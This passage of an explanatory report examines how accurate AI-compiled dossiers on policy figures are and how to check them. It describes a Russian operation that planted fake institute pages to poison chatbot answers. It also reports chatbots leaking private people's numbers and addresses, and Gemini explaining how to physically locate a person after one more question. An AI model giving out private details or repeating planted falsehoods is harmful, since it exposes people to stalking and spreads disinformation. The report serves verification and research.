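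False pages can also back one another up. The operators tried to put fabricated papers by fictitious authors on real platforms that host academic research, Brandt reports, citing Meta. RBC-Ukraine describes leaked documents about other, more extensive Russian plans for a network of imitation Wikipedias and sham think tanks. It quotes Katerina Sedova of the Atlantic Council, who calls such flooding an "indirect way of breaking into popular chatbots". Individuals can plant false information too. Landymore (2026) recounts in *AI Chatbots Won't Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop* that a BBC journalist easily got ChatGPT to tell other users that he was a champion hot dog eater, a story he had invented for the purpose.

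No policy dossier is known to have copied a false affiliation from the Burke Institute, and OpenAI judged the operation's audience to be small. But a small audience matters less here than it would for propaganda, because a retrieval system may find a page that almost no one has read. Before the operation was exposed in August 2026, a dossier that wrongly placed an expert at the Burke Institute would have given her only an obscure affiliation. It would now link her to a Russian influence operation.

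Deleting every mention of the institute from a dossier would go too far, because some people do seem to have represented it. OpenAI found traces of a handful of individuals in Israel who appear to have done so in article submissions and at conferences, but could not determine how they were related to the operators in Russia. The institute rejects the accusation. In a statement quoted by Fortune (2026), it argued that third parties' use of its name or publications is not evidence of cooperation. It is fair to apply the same rule to the experts on the institute's roster, since its use of their names is not evidence that they cooperated with it.

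### Wrong and private contact details

A phone number contains almost no clue to its owner, so a wrong extension looks as plausible as the right one. Misstated views can be easier to catch, since a sentence that misstates Farrowby's may sound odd to a colleague. A model that doesn't have the number can still predict digits in a familiar pattern, and the result may well be somebody else's number.

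Chatbots have given out private individuals' phone numbers as business contacts. In June 2025, Meta's assistant on WhatsApp gave a private individual's number to a user who wanted a train company's number, according to OECD's *Meta AI Chatbot on WhatsApp Leaks Private Phone Number in Privacy Breach* (2025). Pérez Colomé's *El extraño caso del hombre cuyo número de teléfono la IA no* (2026) reports that a man named Fernando received at least eight calls or messages between August and October 2026 from customers of cosmetic clinics and online pharmacies. Gemini and ChatGPT had both given out his number. Radar Digital's *Gemini and ChatGPT disclose engineer's personal phone number* (2026) identifies him as an engineer in Spain. Two companies' models are unlikely to have invented the same nine digits independently, so the likeliest cause is one or more pages that put his number near the names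 of those businesses.

Inland Fireworks, a company in New South Wales, asked ChatGPT how to challenge the seizure of fireworks worth $80,000. ChatGPT gave it a nonexistent email address for the state's Industrial Relations Commission, and the company sent its application there a day before the deadline. According to Bureau of AI's *ChatGPT gave Inland Fireworks a wrong email address* (2026), the commissioner refused to accept the application or allow more time, and the company faces a bill of more than $100,000 for destroying the fireworks.

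The largest test concerns companies rather than people. Seer Interactive, a marketing agency, put 178 questions about brands to seven models. *AI Models Provide Incorrect Phone Numbers 36% of the Time* reports that the models gave a number for 91% of the questions, and that 64% matched the brand's customer service page. The 36% in the title is probably too high. The least accurate model, ChatGPT, scored 68%, so 64% can't be the models' average accuracy on the numbers they gave. If the 64% is a share of all the questions, including those that got no number, then about 30% of the numbers failed to match. Some of those may have been valid numbers for another department. The agency found that 59% of the cited sources were third-party sites, where numbers can be out of date.

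Futurism's test of Grok is the only one of these that counts results for named individuals:

| Grok's answers about 33 private people | Number |
|---|---|
| Current home address | 10 |
| Former home address | 7 |
| Work address | 4 |
| Details of somebody else | About a dozen |

Harrison Dupré reports that in a December 2025 test of 33 names, Grok refused only once and often gave phone numbers, emails and the names and addresses of relatives without being asked. ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude declined similar requests. The sample is too small to give a precise rate.

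For these people the correct answers were more dangerous than the wrong ones, since anyone could have used them to turn up at the door. A home address has no obvious use in a policy dossier, but a general request such as "find her contact details" doesn't exclude one. Refusals don't fully protect people. Gemini refused to give a writer at the Electronic Privacy Information Center somebody's home address, but after one more question it gave instructions for physically locating a person. Researchers at the University of Washington are studying how people can use chatbots to find personal information, according to the University of Washington Security and Privacy Research Lab's *AI Chatbots Are Giving Out People's Real Phone Numbers* (2026).

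Some contact details are out of date. A reporter at Gizmodo asked ChatGPT for his own phone number and received one he had given up a few years earlier. The number apparently came from a PDF of a public records request he had made. The answer included a reasonable warning that the number might no longer be active, but someone who copies the number into the contact field of a dossier will probably leave the warning out.

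No one appears to have tested language models on the details a policy office needs most, the work phone numbers and email addresses of named professionals. Errors in these can go unnoticed. An email to a nonexistent address usually bounces, but one to the wrong Farrowby may get no reply, and the office may conclude that the economist isn't interested in giving evidence. Any confidential draft attached to the email would also have gone to a stranger.

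## How often a dossier contains an error

There appears to be no published audit in which graders check every claim in a sample of machine-compiled dossiers on policy figures and report how many are false. The audits of chatbots' news answers and of reference lists each cover one kind of claim, and neither starts from a named person. Anyone who wants an error rate for dossiers has to estimate it from tests of similar tasks.

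### The nearest measurements

In the closest test, by Zhu and colleagues, about one in ten claims in model-written biographies of 398 senior officials was unsupported. Those claims concerned jobs, education, party membership and relatives. The test did not cover quotes, policy positions or contact details.

Asking for more facts also produced more errors. When the models worked only from Wikipedia pages, their precision was 5.1 percentage points higher, but the share of known facts they recovered was 17.4 points lower.

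High precision in this test also does not mean that the claims are true. The model that judged them compared them with pages the systems had collected, so it could accept a false claim if a page contained the same error. In a similar test by Zhu, the systems had 87% to 91% of their claims accepted. A separate search service rechecked 2,243 accepted facts about 100 officials, and 82 of them, or 3.7%, were false. If the same share of all accepted claims was false, and every rejected claim was false, then 12% to 16% of the systems' claims were wrong. This rough estimate may be too high, because some of the rejected claims could be true.

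General research agents do not seem much better. Rao and colleagues cite one evaluation in which 78% to 94% of the agents' citations supported their claims, and another in which the best agent scored 68% for factual accuracy.

### Facts that appear only once

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

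Their explanation starts with the first stage of training, in which a model learns to imitate a huge body of text. A model can learn to spell words it has rarely seen because spelling follows patterns, but birthdays follow none. A model that has not read Kalai's birthday cannot work it out from other facts about him, so it has no basis for preferring the right date to the 364 wrong ones. Kalai and colleagues prove that a model's rate of false statements is at least roughly twice its error rate at the simpler task of telling valid statements from invalid ones, so it will produce falsehoods where it cannot tell them apart.

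They also show how to estimate the error rate. Suppose the training text states 1,000 birthdays, and 200 of them appear only once. The share of facts that appear exactly once, here 20%, is called the singleton rate. A model that has just finished this stage should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The reasoning comes from Alan Turing, who used the share of things seen exactly once in a sample to estimate the chance that the next thing will be new. If a fifth of the birthdays appeared only once, then about a fifth of the birthdays that users later ask for probably never appeared at all.

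The result is a lower bound, but it doesn't make hallucination inevitable, because a model that always answered "I don't know" would never state a falsehood. Such a model would imitate its training text poorly, though, so this stage of training pushes models away from that answer.

Later training could teach a model to answer "I don't know", but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this. Most give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing can raise the score but never lower it. Nine of the ten widely used tests they examined graded this way, and the tenth gave only partial credit for expressing uncertainty. They propose that tests state a confidence threshold, t, and deduct t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer. At a threshold of 90%, a wrong answer loses nine points. A model that is 80% sure can then expect 0.8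 − 0.2 × 9 = −1 point from answering, so it does better to say "I don't know" and score zero.

Leading models still differ widely in how often they guess. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests models, reported in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) that GPT-6.2 Astra guessed on 59% of the questions it could not answer correctly in the firm's AA-Omniscience test. In late October the firm had measured 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. Because these rates leave out the questions a model answered correctly, they matter most when the model knows little.

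Suppose two models each know the answers to 95% of a compiler's questions about a famous senator. The first guesses on 59% of the rest and gets 3% of all the questions wrong. The second guesses on 4% of the rest and gets almost none wrong. If each model knew only 10% of the answers about Odile Farrowby, an obscure economist, the first would get 53% of the questions wrong and the second 4%. The 95% and 10% figures are invented, and the test doesn't ask about obscure economists, but the choice of model probably matters far more for Farrowby than for the senator.

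Kalai and colleagues say their analysis also covers models with web search. When a search finds nothing, the model must still either guess or decline to answer. Farrowby's former job title may also appear on only one page, in which case the model can't check it against another.

### Tests on named people

In 2023, Sewon Min and colleagues published FActScore, a test that splits a model-written biography into single claims and checks each one against Wikipedia. Emmenegger, Olausson and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling*, had Llama-3.3-70B, an open model, write about 682 of the test's subjects. Their method discards drafts whose confidence scores are too low, and it can hold the share of false claims to a chosen limit. When the model knew little about a person, however, the method could meet a strict limit only by declining to write the biography.

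Accuracy on FActScore has improved a great deal. In a chart OpenAI published for GPT-5, five of its models with web browsing had hallucination rates between 0.6% and 5.7% on FActScore and two similar tests. FActScore only covers people with a Wikipedia article, so it is much easier than compiling a dossier on somebody like Farrowby.

Another OpenAI test, PersonQA, asks models questions about people. Blockchain.News' *PersonQA Benchmark Reveals Increasing Hallucination Rates in OpenAI Models* (2026) reports hallucination rates of 16% for o1, 33% for the later o3 and 48% for the smaller o4-mini. OpenAI has since replaced all three, so the figures are mainly useful as evidence that a newer model isn't necessarily more accurate about people.

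*Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference* (Cowen-Breen, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) contains the largest recent set of model-written biographies of specialists. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote biographies of 524 computer scientists, then graded each one against a list of known facts about the person, by majority vote over five attempts. An earlier study found that a ChatGPT model agreed with human graders more than 95% of the time on this task, but a model that grades its own work may repeat its own mistakes. The paper tests a cheaper way to estimate an error rate, and its results concern the precision of the estimate.

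The method also misses errors that don't contradict a fact on its list of known facts. One biography says Richard Hamming, a pioneer of error-correcting codes, joined Bell Labs in 1945. The list gives 1946, so the pair counts as inconsistent. If the biography had invented a criminal conviction, the method would have missed it unless a listed fact contradicted it.

Dossiers on less prominent people contain far more errors when the model has no search tool. *Profiling for Pennies* (2026) describes a test on 30 consenting computer scientists, picked at random from the first authors of papers at a recent conference. Qwen3 Coder refused to profile 97% of them and Doubao 1.5 Pro refused 70%, while DeepSeek V3 refused nobody and gave about three facts per person. People checked each fact from the three models and found none correct.

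At the other extreme, a model may only have to summarise one page known to be about the right person. In *Wiki-Talkie* (2026), a benchmark of simulated participants in online discussions, a model wrote profiles of users from their own user pages. The researchers checked 50 profiles by hand and found that the pages supported all of them, apart from some imprecise details. These two tests suggest that the error rate depends less on the model than on whether it has the right page.

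In *Auditing the Synthetic Memoir*, Renze (2026) checked a book of 366 short first-person anecdotes about her own life that OpenAI's models had drafted. The models had received a template, two sample entries and a quotation for each day, but not her records. A Claude-based grader compared every anecdote with her memoirs, talks and other documents. The grader found that these documents supported 12 anecdotes and contradicted 19. They neither supported nor contradicted the other 335, so some of those may be true.

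Newer models did no better. On a sample of 60 days, graders could not corroborate any anecdote by GPT-5.4 or Claude Sonnet 5. When GPT-5.4 received extracts from Renze's records and an instruction to use only corroborated material, they corroborated ten. These rates don't transfer to dossiers, because the study covers one person and writing a memoir encourages invention in a way that compiling a dossier doesn't. The 12 anecdotes that survived checking fit Kalai and colleagues' account, since nearly all of them concerned well-documented parts of her career or stories she had told in public for years.

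### From a rate per claim to a chance per dossier

Suppose that a dossier contains n claims, each with the same chance p of being false, and that the errors are independent, meaning that one false claim doesn't change the chance of another. Each claim is true with probability 1 − p, so all n are true with probability (1 − p)^n, and the chance of at least one error is 1 − (1 − p)^n.

| Error rate per claim | 10 claims | 30 claims | 100 claims |
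|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 5% | 14% | 39% |
| 2% | 18% | 45% | 87% |
| 5% | 40% | 79% | 99% |
| 10% | 65% | 96% | Nearly 100% |

The rates in OpenAI's chart for people with Wikipedia articles fall roughly between the first and third rows. The rate for Zhu and colleagues' biographies of officials belongs in the last row. At that rate, a dossier of 30 claims would contain three false ones on average, and fewer than one dossier in 20 would be free of errors. For a 95% chance that all 30 claims are right, the error rate would have to be below 0.17%, or about one claim in 600. No test of model-written biographies has shown a rate that low.

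Errors in real dossiers are not independent. The same falsehoods kept returning in Renze's anecdotes, including children she doesn't have, an ocean-sailing past and a car accident in adulthood. Conflation also puts many errors into one dossier at once. This table shows how much the pattern matters when 5% of all claims are false and each dossier has 30 claims:

| How the errors fall | Dossiers with at least one error |
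|---|---|
| Independently, at 5% for everyone | 79% |
| At 1% for well-known subjects and 9% for obscure ones, in equal numbers | 60% |
| Half independently, and half in the one dossier in 20 that is partly about somebody else | 56% |
| All in one dossier in ten, where half the claims are false | 10% |

In the second row, the chance that a dossier contains an error is 26% for a well-known subject and 94% for an obscure one. An office that knew only the 5% average would trust the obscure subject's dossier far too much. When errors cluster as in the last row, a reader who finds one false claim should expect about half of the others to be false too, whereas if errors were independent, one false claim would be no reason to doubt the others.

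All of these figures count every error equally, which is their biggest weakness as a guide to harm. A dossier of 30 claims with ten wrong dates scores 67% for accuracy, while one with 29 correct claims and a false claim of a conviction for assault scores 97%, though almost anyone would rather be the subject of the first. Wrong dates are embarrassing, but a short email can usually correct them. A false claim of a conviction can lead a host to withdraw an invitation, as happened to Ashley MacIsaac, and the host then has no reason to check again. A useful error rate therefore has to measure the share of dossiers that contain a serious error.

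### People make errors too

Human researchers also make mistakes, so a dossier's error rate means little without a human error rate for comparison. Zhu and colleagues compared how well language models and trained research assistants turned the same online encyclopedia entries, on 197 Chinese officials, into structured career records. The two best models found 9 to 10 percentage points more of the true career events than the assistants did, which the team attributes partly to the assistants' fatigue and selective reading. But this tested only the easy part of compiling a dossier, which is copying facts from an entry known to be about the right person.

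Studies of medical journals and newspapers give an idea of how often professionals misreport their sources. Jergas and Baethge (2015), in *Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles*, pooled 28 studies that had checked whether cited papers supported the statements that cited them. About 25% of the citations had an error, and nearly half of those errors were major. Their 2025 update put the overall error rate at about 17%. Scott Maier, in *Accuracy Matters* (2005), surveyed 4,800 people whom 14 American newspapers had used as sources, and they found errors in 61% of the local news and feature stories. If each story contained 30 checkable claims and the errors were independent, that rate would mean about 3% of the claims were wrong.

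These figures do not justify using a dossier unchecked. A citation in a medical paper often supports a fine point of interpretation, and a newspaper's sources may count emphasis as an error when the reporter considers it fair, whereas a job title is either right or wrong. People probably also make different kinds of errors from language models. A tired researcher may miss a job or copy the wrong year but is unlikely to invent a board seat. Still, the human error rates are high enough that a dossier compiled by hand can't be assumed to be free of errors.

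### An audit that would answer the question

A proper audit would compare machine-compiled and human-compiled dossiers on the same people. It should include the people policy offices look up, such as think-tank analysts, academics, campaigners and local officials as well as legislators. The sample should contain enough obscure people, people from outside the English-speaking world and people with common names to estimate an error rate for each group.

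A current research agent and an experienced researcher would each compile a dossier on every subject. The researcher would receive the same request as the agent and a fixed number of hours. Both dossiers would have to cover quotes, publications, positions, connections and contact details, with errors counted separately for each, because a single total would not show that a tool is excellent on job titles but poor on quotes. Graders would also need to record what each dossier left out, because counting only errors would favor the shorter dossier.

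Two people who don't know who compiled the dossier should grade each claim, checking sources beyond the page it cites. They would mark each claim true, false or impossible to establish, and each false claim serious or minor. The definitions of these categories would need testing beforehand. When independent graders repeated part of Renze's audit, they agreed with the original on whether an anecdote had support in 95% and 98% of cases, but on the finer categories in only 63% and 82%.

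Subjects should settle disputes if they are willing. Renze's grader flagged claims about her education as false, but she confirmed that they were true. However, subjects have an interest in denying unflattering facts, so graders should ask them for evidence.

The number of subjects an audit needs depends on the question. Suppose that 10% of machine-compiled dossiers and 5% of human ones contain a serious error. Detecting that difference in four audits out of five would take roughly 430 dossiers of each kind. With 30 claims per dossier, the graders would have to check almost 26,000 claims. The agent's dossiers would be cheap, since Zhu and colleagues spent about 15 cents per official. The human ones would take more than 3,000 hours at seven hours each, the time that the best researcher needed for the Luxembourg diplomat. That workload may be why nobody has done this comparison.

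Machine graders could reduce the work of checking minor claims, using the statistical approach that Cowen-Breen and colleagues build on. A model grades every claim and people grade a random sample. The estimated error rate is the share of all claims that the model flags as wrong, plus the share that people flag in the sample, minus the share that the model flags in the sample. For example, if the model flags 4% of all claims, and in the sample people flag 6.5% and the model flags 4.2%, the estimate is 4% + 6.5% − 4.2% = 6.3%. The sample corrects the model's bias on average but doesn't identify which unsampled claims are wrong, so people would still have to check every claim that could do serious harm.

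A single office can run a much smaller version on its own past dossiers, provided that it interprets the result cautiously. If it checks 40 of them thoroughly and finds no serious error, the true share of dossiers with a serious error could still be as high as 7%.

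## Checking a dossier before it is used

A compiler can test every claim in a dossier with five questions. Does the cited source exist? Does it support the claim? Is it about the subject, or about somebody with the same name? Is the claim still true? What does the subject say? The questions run roughly from the easiest to check to the hardest. Opening a link takes seconds, whereas Odile Farrowby may take a week to answer a question, and asking her reveals that somebody is compiling a dossier on her.

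### The five checks

| Check | Errors it catches | Errors it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Existence: open the cited source | Invented reports, dead links | Real sources that say something else |
| Support: read the passage and the text around it | Invented or altered quotes, missing conditions, exaggerated connections | False statements in the source itself |
| Identity: match the person in the source to the subject | Conflation with a namesake | False pages that use the subject's real details |
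| Date: look for anything more recent | Old jobs, abandoned views | Changes that nobody has published |
| Subject: ask her | Errors that no document reveals | True claims that she denies, and everything if she doesn't reply |

To confirm that a report exists, a checker should open the text itself, because a Google Scholar entry shows only that somebody has cited the title. If no copy turns up, the accurate note is "no copy found", since much policy writing never reaches a database and the report may still exist.

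The support check takes more reading. Searching a transcript for "better manners" will find Farrowby's sentence but won't show whether she was giving her own view or summarising an opponent's. If the source is a news story, the checker should trace the words to a recording, a transcript or something the person quoted wrote, because a newspaper can print an invented quote, as The Economic Times did with one attributed to Nina Jankowicz.

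It is safer to confirm that a source concerns the right person in a separate step from the support check, because a checker who has found the right words under the right name is likely to stop there. Two details that a namesake is unlikely to share, such as an employer and a degree, are usually enough, and at least one should come from a page that the subject or her employer controls. The Burke Institute's author page for Kate Howell had her real name and photograph, so only comparing it with her university profile would have exposed the problem.

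All five checks start from a claim in the dossier, so they can't catch what the model left out. Comparing the dossier with the subject's CV is a quick way to spot missing jobs and publications, but it won't reveal anything she would rather leave off her CV.

### Six claims about Odile Farrowby

Suppose a committee's staff ask a model for a dossier on Farrowby before inviting her to give evidence again. It contains six claims, each with a source:

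- Quote: "A carbon border tax is a tariff with better manners," she told the committee in March 2024 (official transcript).
- Report: she wrote *Border Taxes and the Steel Trade* in 2019 (Google Scholar).
- Position: she opposes public subsidies for new nuclear plants (the same transcript).
- Board seat: she sits on the advisory board of Tarnbeck Cells (a page on the company's site).
- Meeting: in May 2025 she met the grid operator about a new substation (a town council's minutes).
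- Email address: her address at the Northmere Institute (its staff page).

| Claim | Exists? | Supported? | Same person? | Still true? | Farrowby's answer | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quote | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, with its date | Confirms it | Keep |
| Report | No copy found | Can't check | Can't check | Can't check | Never wrote it | Delete |
| Position | Yes | In part | Yes | No later statement found | Confirms her condition | Rewrite |
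| Board seat | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Left in 2023 | Put in the past tense |
| Meeting | Yes | Yes | No | Irrelevant | Wasn't there | Delete |
| Email address | Yes | Yes | Yes | Apparently | Gives a new one | Replace |

The checker reads the page around the quote and finds that Farrowby was giving her own view, so the quote passes. The report has a Google Scholar entry and three citations, but the checker can't find a copy through Northmere's catalogue or the papers that cite it. In the transcript, Farrowby also says she would accept nuclear subsidies if the state took a share of the profits, so the checker changes the entry to "In March 2024 Farrowby opposed public subsidies for new nuclear plants unless the state took a share of the profits; no later statement found."

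The Tarnbeck page is genuine but dates from 2022, and she isn't on the company's current list of advisers. The council's minutes name an Odile Farrowby and concern electricity, which is probably why the search ranked them highly. The attendance list describes this Odile Farrowby as a councillor, so she is the dentist. The email address passes the first four checks because Northmere hasn't updated its staff page. Nobody notices the mistake until a message bounces and somebody phones the institute.

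After the checks, only the quote is unchanged. A real dossier should have far fewer errors than this one, which has an error for every check to find. An office that only opened the links would have caught one of the five errors, and reading the sources as well would have caught a second.

Farrowby's answers alone would have exposed all five, but many subjects won't reply, and a subject can deny something true. Some offices can't ask at all because they are preparing to question a hostile witness. It is therefore reasonable to check the documents first, then send her specific questions about whatever they don't settle. The first message should contain none of the dossier, since nobody has yet confirmed that the address is hers.

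### What newsrooms and Wikipedia require

The Associated Press (AP), an American news agency, has a rule that suits dossiers well. In 2023, Barrett's *Standards around generative AI* told AP staff to treat anything a generative tool produces as "unvetted source material", to apply AP's usual sourcing standards to it, and not to use material if they had any doubt about its authenticity. AP revised its guidelines in July 2026. According to MediaPost's *AP Revises Its AI Newsroom Guidelines* (2026), AP journalists may now use AI for early research and for summarising documents, but AI cannot replace source verification or fact-checking, and a journalist must review all output.

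The New York Times's principles, which InPublishing reproduces, require that any use of generative AI "begin with factual information vetted by our journalists" and that editors review the result. According to AP's *Updates to generative AI standards*, AP followed the same order in its early experiments, in which a journalist wrote each story before a model translated or summarized it. Most machine-compiled dossiers reverse that order, because the model generates the factual claims first and a person checks them afterwards, if at all.

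The Times bars staff from using AI to draft or significantly revise an article, according to eWeek's *The Gray Lady On the Cutting Edge*. Freelancers face a stricter rule. Harrison Dupré quotes an email telling them not to submit anything that generative AI tools have "generated, modified or enhanced". Arab News' *NYT warns freelancers over AI use following string of accidents* (2026) reports that the Times sent the email in May 2026, soon after it corrected the invented quote in an article by its Canada bureau chief. The ban on freelancers would not have prevented that error, because the bureau chief worked under the separate guidelines for staff.

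A BBC representative said in an interview published by the EBU (2025) that the broadcaster's internal guidance rules out using generative AI directly to create news, current affairs or factual content, though the BBC sees value in using it for summaries and reformatting. If a dossier counts as factual content, BBC staff could not have a model write one under that guidance, whereas AP's rules apparently allow a model-written one as a starting point.

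Reuters concentrates on approving tools. CJR's *How to Develop AI Guidelines* (2026) describes a committee, chaired by the editor in chief, that meets monthly to test AI tools against the agency's standards and can shut down any that cause problems. All staff take a refresher course every year. Every Bloomberg journalist is responsible for every word they publish, according to the same article.

These rules mostly specify who has to verify, with little detail on how. *Newsroom Policies for AI in Journalism*, a research review by the journalism policy centre CNTI, finds that newsrooms with AI policies emphasise human verification, but that not all newsrooms have such policies yet. The rules also tend to apply at publication. Steigenberger's *Does AI-generated content change editorial standards?* explains that the code enforced by IPSO, a British press regulator, covers all published content,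 whatever tools produced it. An internal dossier is never published. Politico's managers made a similar distinction when they argued that Report Builder wasn't journalism, but an arbitrator ruled against them.

Wikipedia's rules fit an internal dossier better, even though its articles are public. Wikipedia's biographies of living persons policy, in its May 2024 version, covers drafts, discussion pages and even editors' summaries of their changes. Several of its requirements would work in a policy office:

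- Every quotation needs a citation beside it.
- Whoever adds a claim has to supply the evidence for it.
- Editors must immediately delete a contentious claim that has a poor source or none, even if the claim is flattering.
- If reliable sources disagree about a birth date, the article gives every date they support.
- If a subject denies an allegation that belongs in the article, the article reports the denial.

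The policy also warns editors about circular reporting, in which a publication copies a claim from Wikipedia and an editor later cites that publication as proof. Checking a dossier against a page that a model wrote can be circular in the same way.

Some of the policy doesn't suit dossiers. It bars phone numbers, email addresses and postal addresses, but a dossier usually needs at least a work email. It also tells editors not to support claims about living people with court records and other public documents, which policy researchers use all the time. The reason for that rule still applies to researchers, though, because a court record with a matching name can easily lead them to attribute a stranger's conviction to the person in the dossier.

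In March 2026 Wikipedia's editors went beyond checking machine-written text and restricted its use. The new rule, quoted in 404 Media's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content*, prohibits using language models "to generate or rewrite article content", with a few exceptions. *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content* (Adair, 2026) reports that editors may accept a model's suggestions for polishing their own writing if they review them and the model adds no content of its own. That exception would suit an office that asks a model to shorten a checked dossier, as long as somebody compares the two versions.

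Universities have rules for research rather than for publishing. The University of York's *Responsible AI Use in Research* presents a policy and best-practice document that the university approved after consulting its departments, with a working group to keep it current. *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing* reports that staff at Wiki Education, whose programmes bring new editors to Wikipedia, spot-checked the newcomers' citations in 2025, mainly to make sure the sources were real. Checking that sources exist is a good start, but it would have caught only one of the errors in the Farrowby dossier.

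### How well people check

People who read a text carefully still miss many errors. In *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008) inserted nine major errors into each paper they sent to 607 reviewers for the BMJ, a medical journal. The reviewers found between 2.6 and 3 of the nine on average, and training made little difference. These were flaws in method, which are harder to spot than a wrong employer, but a reviewer can sometimes notice them by thinking about the method. Nobody can tell that Farrowby left a board in 2023 without looking it up. A manager who reads through a finished dossier and approves it will therefore catch very few errors.

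Five rounds of editing failed to catch the invented quotes in Steven Rosenbaum's book. According to CJR, a Wisconsin State Journal reporter lost her job after one of her stories included a business, its owner and a quote that AI had hallucinated. The state bureau chief of Wisconsin Watch, another newsroom, told CJR that his outlet would have caught such an error. He may be right, but Ars Technica also had sensible rules and still published invented quotes.

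Checking one fact at a time works better, though it isn't perfect. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Long-form factuality in large language models*, built a program that splits a model's answer into single facts and searches Google for each. Its verdicts matched those of crowd workers on 72% of about 16,000 facts from model-written biographies. When the team examined 100 of the disagreements, it judged the program right in 76 and the workers right in 19. If that sample is typical, the workers got at least a fifth of the facts wrong. Some of the gap may be because the workers were told to judge the facts against Wikipedia, while the program could search the whole web.

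Citations can make people less careful. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) showed people a chatbot's answers with zero, one or five citations. People trusted the answers more when they had citations, even random ones, but those who checked the citations trusted the answers less. The links in a dossier can therefore reassure readers even if nobody has opened them.

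The links in a dossier often deserve less trust than readers give them. In *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023) audited four search engines that write answers and found that about 75% of the citations supported the sentences they were attached to. The answers that raters found most fluent and useful tended to have weaker citations. Current products are probably better, but a busy office is still likely to judge a dossier by how well it reads.

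One simple precaution is for the checker to open the source and write down what it contains about the subject before reading the dossier's version. A checker who hasn't yet seen the phrase "has worked with Tarnbeck Cells" in the dossier is less likely to read it into an event programme.

### Automated checkers

Software is good at checking whether a reference exists, as Rao and colleagues found when they let models test their own links. It is worse at judging whether a reference is sound. Suppose a list of 20 references has one bad entry. At the rates Badalova and Mayr measured, the most sensitive of their five tools would almost certainly flag the bad entry, but also about ten good ones. The tool with the fewest false alarms would flag about five good ones and have only slightly better than an even chance of catching the bad one. Either tool would help someone who looks up every flagged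 item, but deleting the flagged items without checking them would remove mostly good references.

Checking prose is harder. Axios, an American news site, has been testing whether its in-house editing assistant, Axiomizer, can check facts. Axios's head of standards told the *Columbia Journalism Review* that the tool misses some errors and sometimes flags correct text as wrong, though she thought Axios was getting much closer to a good fact-checker. The *Newsroom Guide for Authentication and Verification in the AI Age* (2026), from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, advises newsrooms not to treat verification tools as definitive judges of what is real or fake.

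A model that checks another model's work may repeat its mistakes. If both read the Burke Institute page that credits Kate Howell with an article about migration, the second will confirm what the first wrote. A checker that must find its own sources is more useful, which may be one reason Wei and colleagues' program did well.

IRE's *Inside The New York Times's A.I. Toolkit* (2025) describes software that scores every AI-written summary against the newspaper's standards and also sends a random sample to human editors. The random sample matters because people who see only flagged items learn about the software's false alarms but not the errors it misses. An office could have a person check every flagged claim in its dossiers and a random sample of, say, 200 unflagged ones. If four of those 200 were false, the estimated error rate among unflagged claims would be about 2%, with a range of roughly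 0.5% to 5% because the sample is small.

### What gets through

Suppose 5% of a model's claims are false and errors are independent. A dossier of 30 claims then has a 79% chance of containing at least one error. If checking removes 80% of the errors, the error rate per claim falls to 1%, and the chance of at least one error falls to about 26%.

| Errors that checking removes | Errors left per 100 dossiers | Dossiers that still contain an error |
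|---|---|---|
| None | 150 | 79% |
| 50% | 75 | 53% |
| 80% | 30 | 26% |
| 90% | 15 | 14% |
| 95% | 7.5 | 7% |

Checking reduces the share of dossiers with an error more slowly than it reduces the number of errors, because many dossiers start with several errors and removing one leaves the others. To bring that share below 5%, checking would have to remove nearly 97% of the errors.

Adding a second checker may not help much, because the two are unlikely to miss errors independently. If they did, and each caught 80% of the errors, together they would miss only 4%, and about 6% of dossiers would still contain an error. But if the errors that the first checker misses come from the sources themselves, a second person who opens the same links will miss them too, and 26% of dossiers will still contain an error. It would be better to give the second person a different job, such as telephoning the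 subject.

### Does checking cancel the time saved?

One objection is that proper checking would leave nobody any reason to use a model. Laid out in steps, it goes like this:

1. The reason to have a model compile a dossier is that it saves time.
2. False claims look like true ones, so nobody can rely on any claim until a person has checked it.
3. Checking a claim means finding a good source and reading it in context, which is most of the work of researching the claim in the first place.
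4. Checking the whole dossier therefore takes about as long as compiling it by hand.
5. So an office that checks properly saves nothing, and an office that saves time hasn't checked properly.

Step 3 is the weakest for long dossiers. Zhu and colleagues' system saved more than six and a half hours on the Luxembourg diplomat. If it saved the same time on a dossier of 30 claims, a person could spend 13 minutes checking each claim before losing the time saved. Most claims should take less, because reading a page that the model has already found is quicker than searching for it. A claim about a person's position can take longer, since checking it may mean reading everything Farrowby has said about nuclear power in ten years. Dossiers compiled by hand need checking too, so using the model doesn't add all of this time.

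The objection is much stronger for short profiles. The Worldcon volunteers expected a search by hand to take 10 to 30 minutes per applicant. An office that checked five claims about each applicant, at four minutes a claim, would spend 20 minutes and lose most of the time saved. The objection also holds for omissions, because making sure that a dossier has left out nothing important requires doing the research again.

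Step 5 can be true for an organisation even when it is false for the person using the model, because somebody else may have to do the checking. An editor who adds machine-written text to Wikipedia saves time, but volunteers then have to verify it. Ilyas Lebleu, who proposed the new rule, told Adair that an AI agent can run "24 hours per day" and cause far more disruption than a human editor. 404 Media quotes a complaint that such cases were overwhelming editors. The same thing happens in a policy office when an intern produces ten dossiers in an afternoon and a senior analyst has to check them.

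The most useful reply is to check claims by severity, which challenges step 2. An office needs less confidence in Farrowby's graduation year than in a claim that she took money from a battery maker. Suppose six of the 30 claims could do real harm if they were false. At a 5% error rate, the chance that at least one of those six is wrong is 26% if nobody checks them. Checks that catch 80% of errors reduce that to about 6%, with a fifth of the work of checking all 30. The other 24 claims would still have a 71% chance of containing an error, so the office has to mark them as unchecked and keep them out of anything it publishes.

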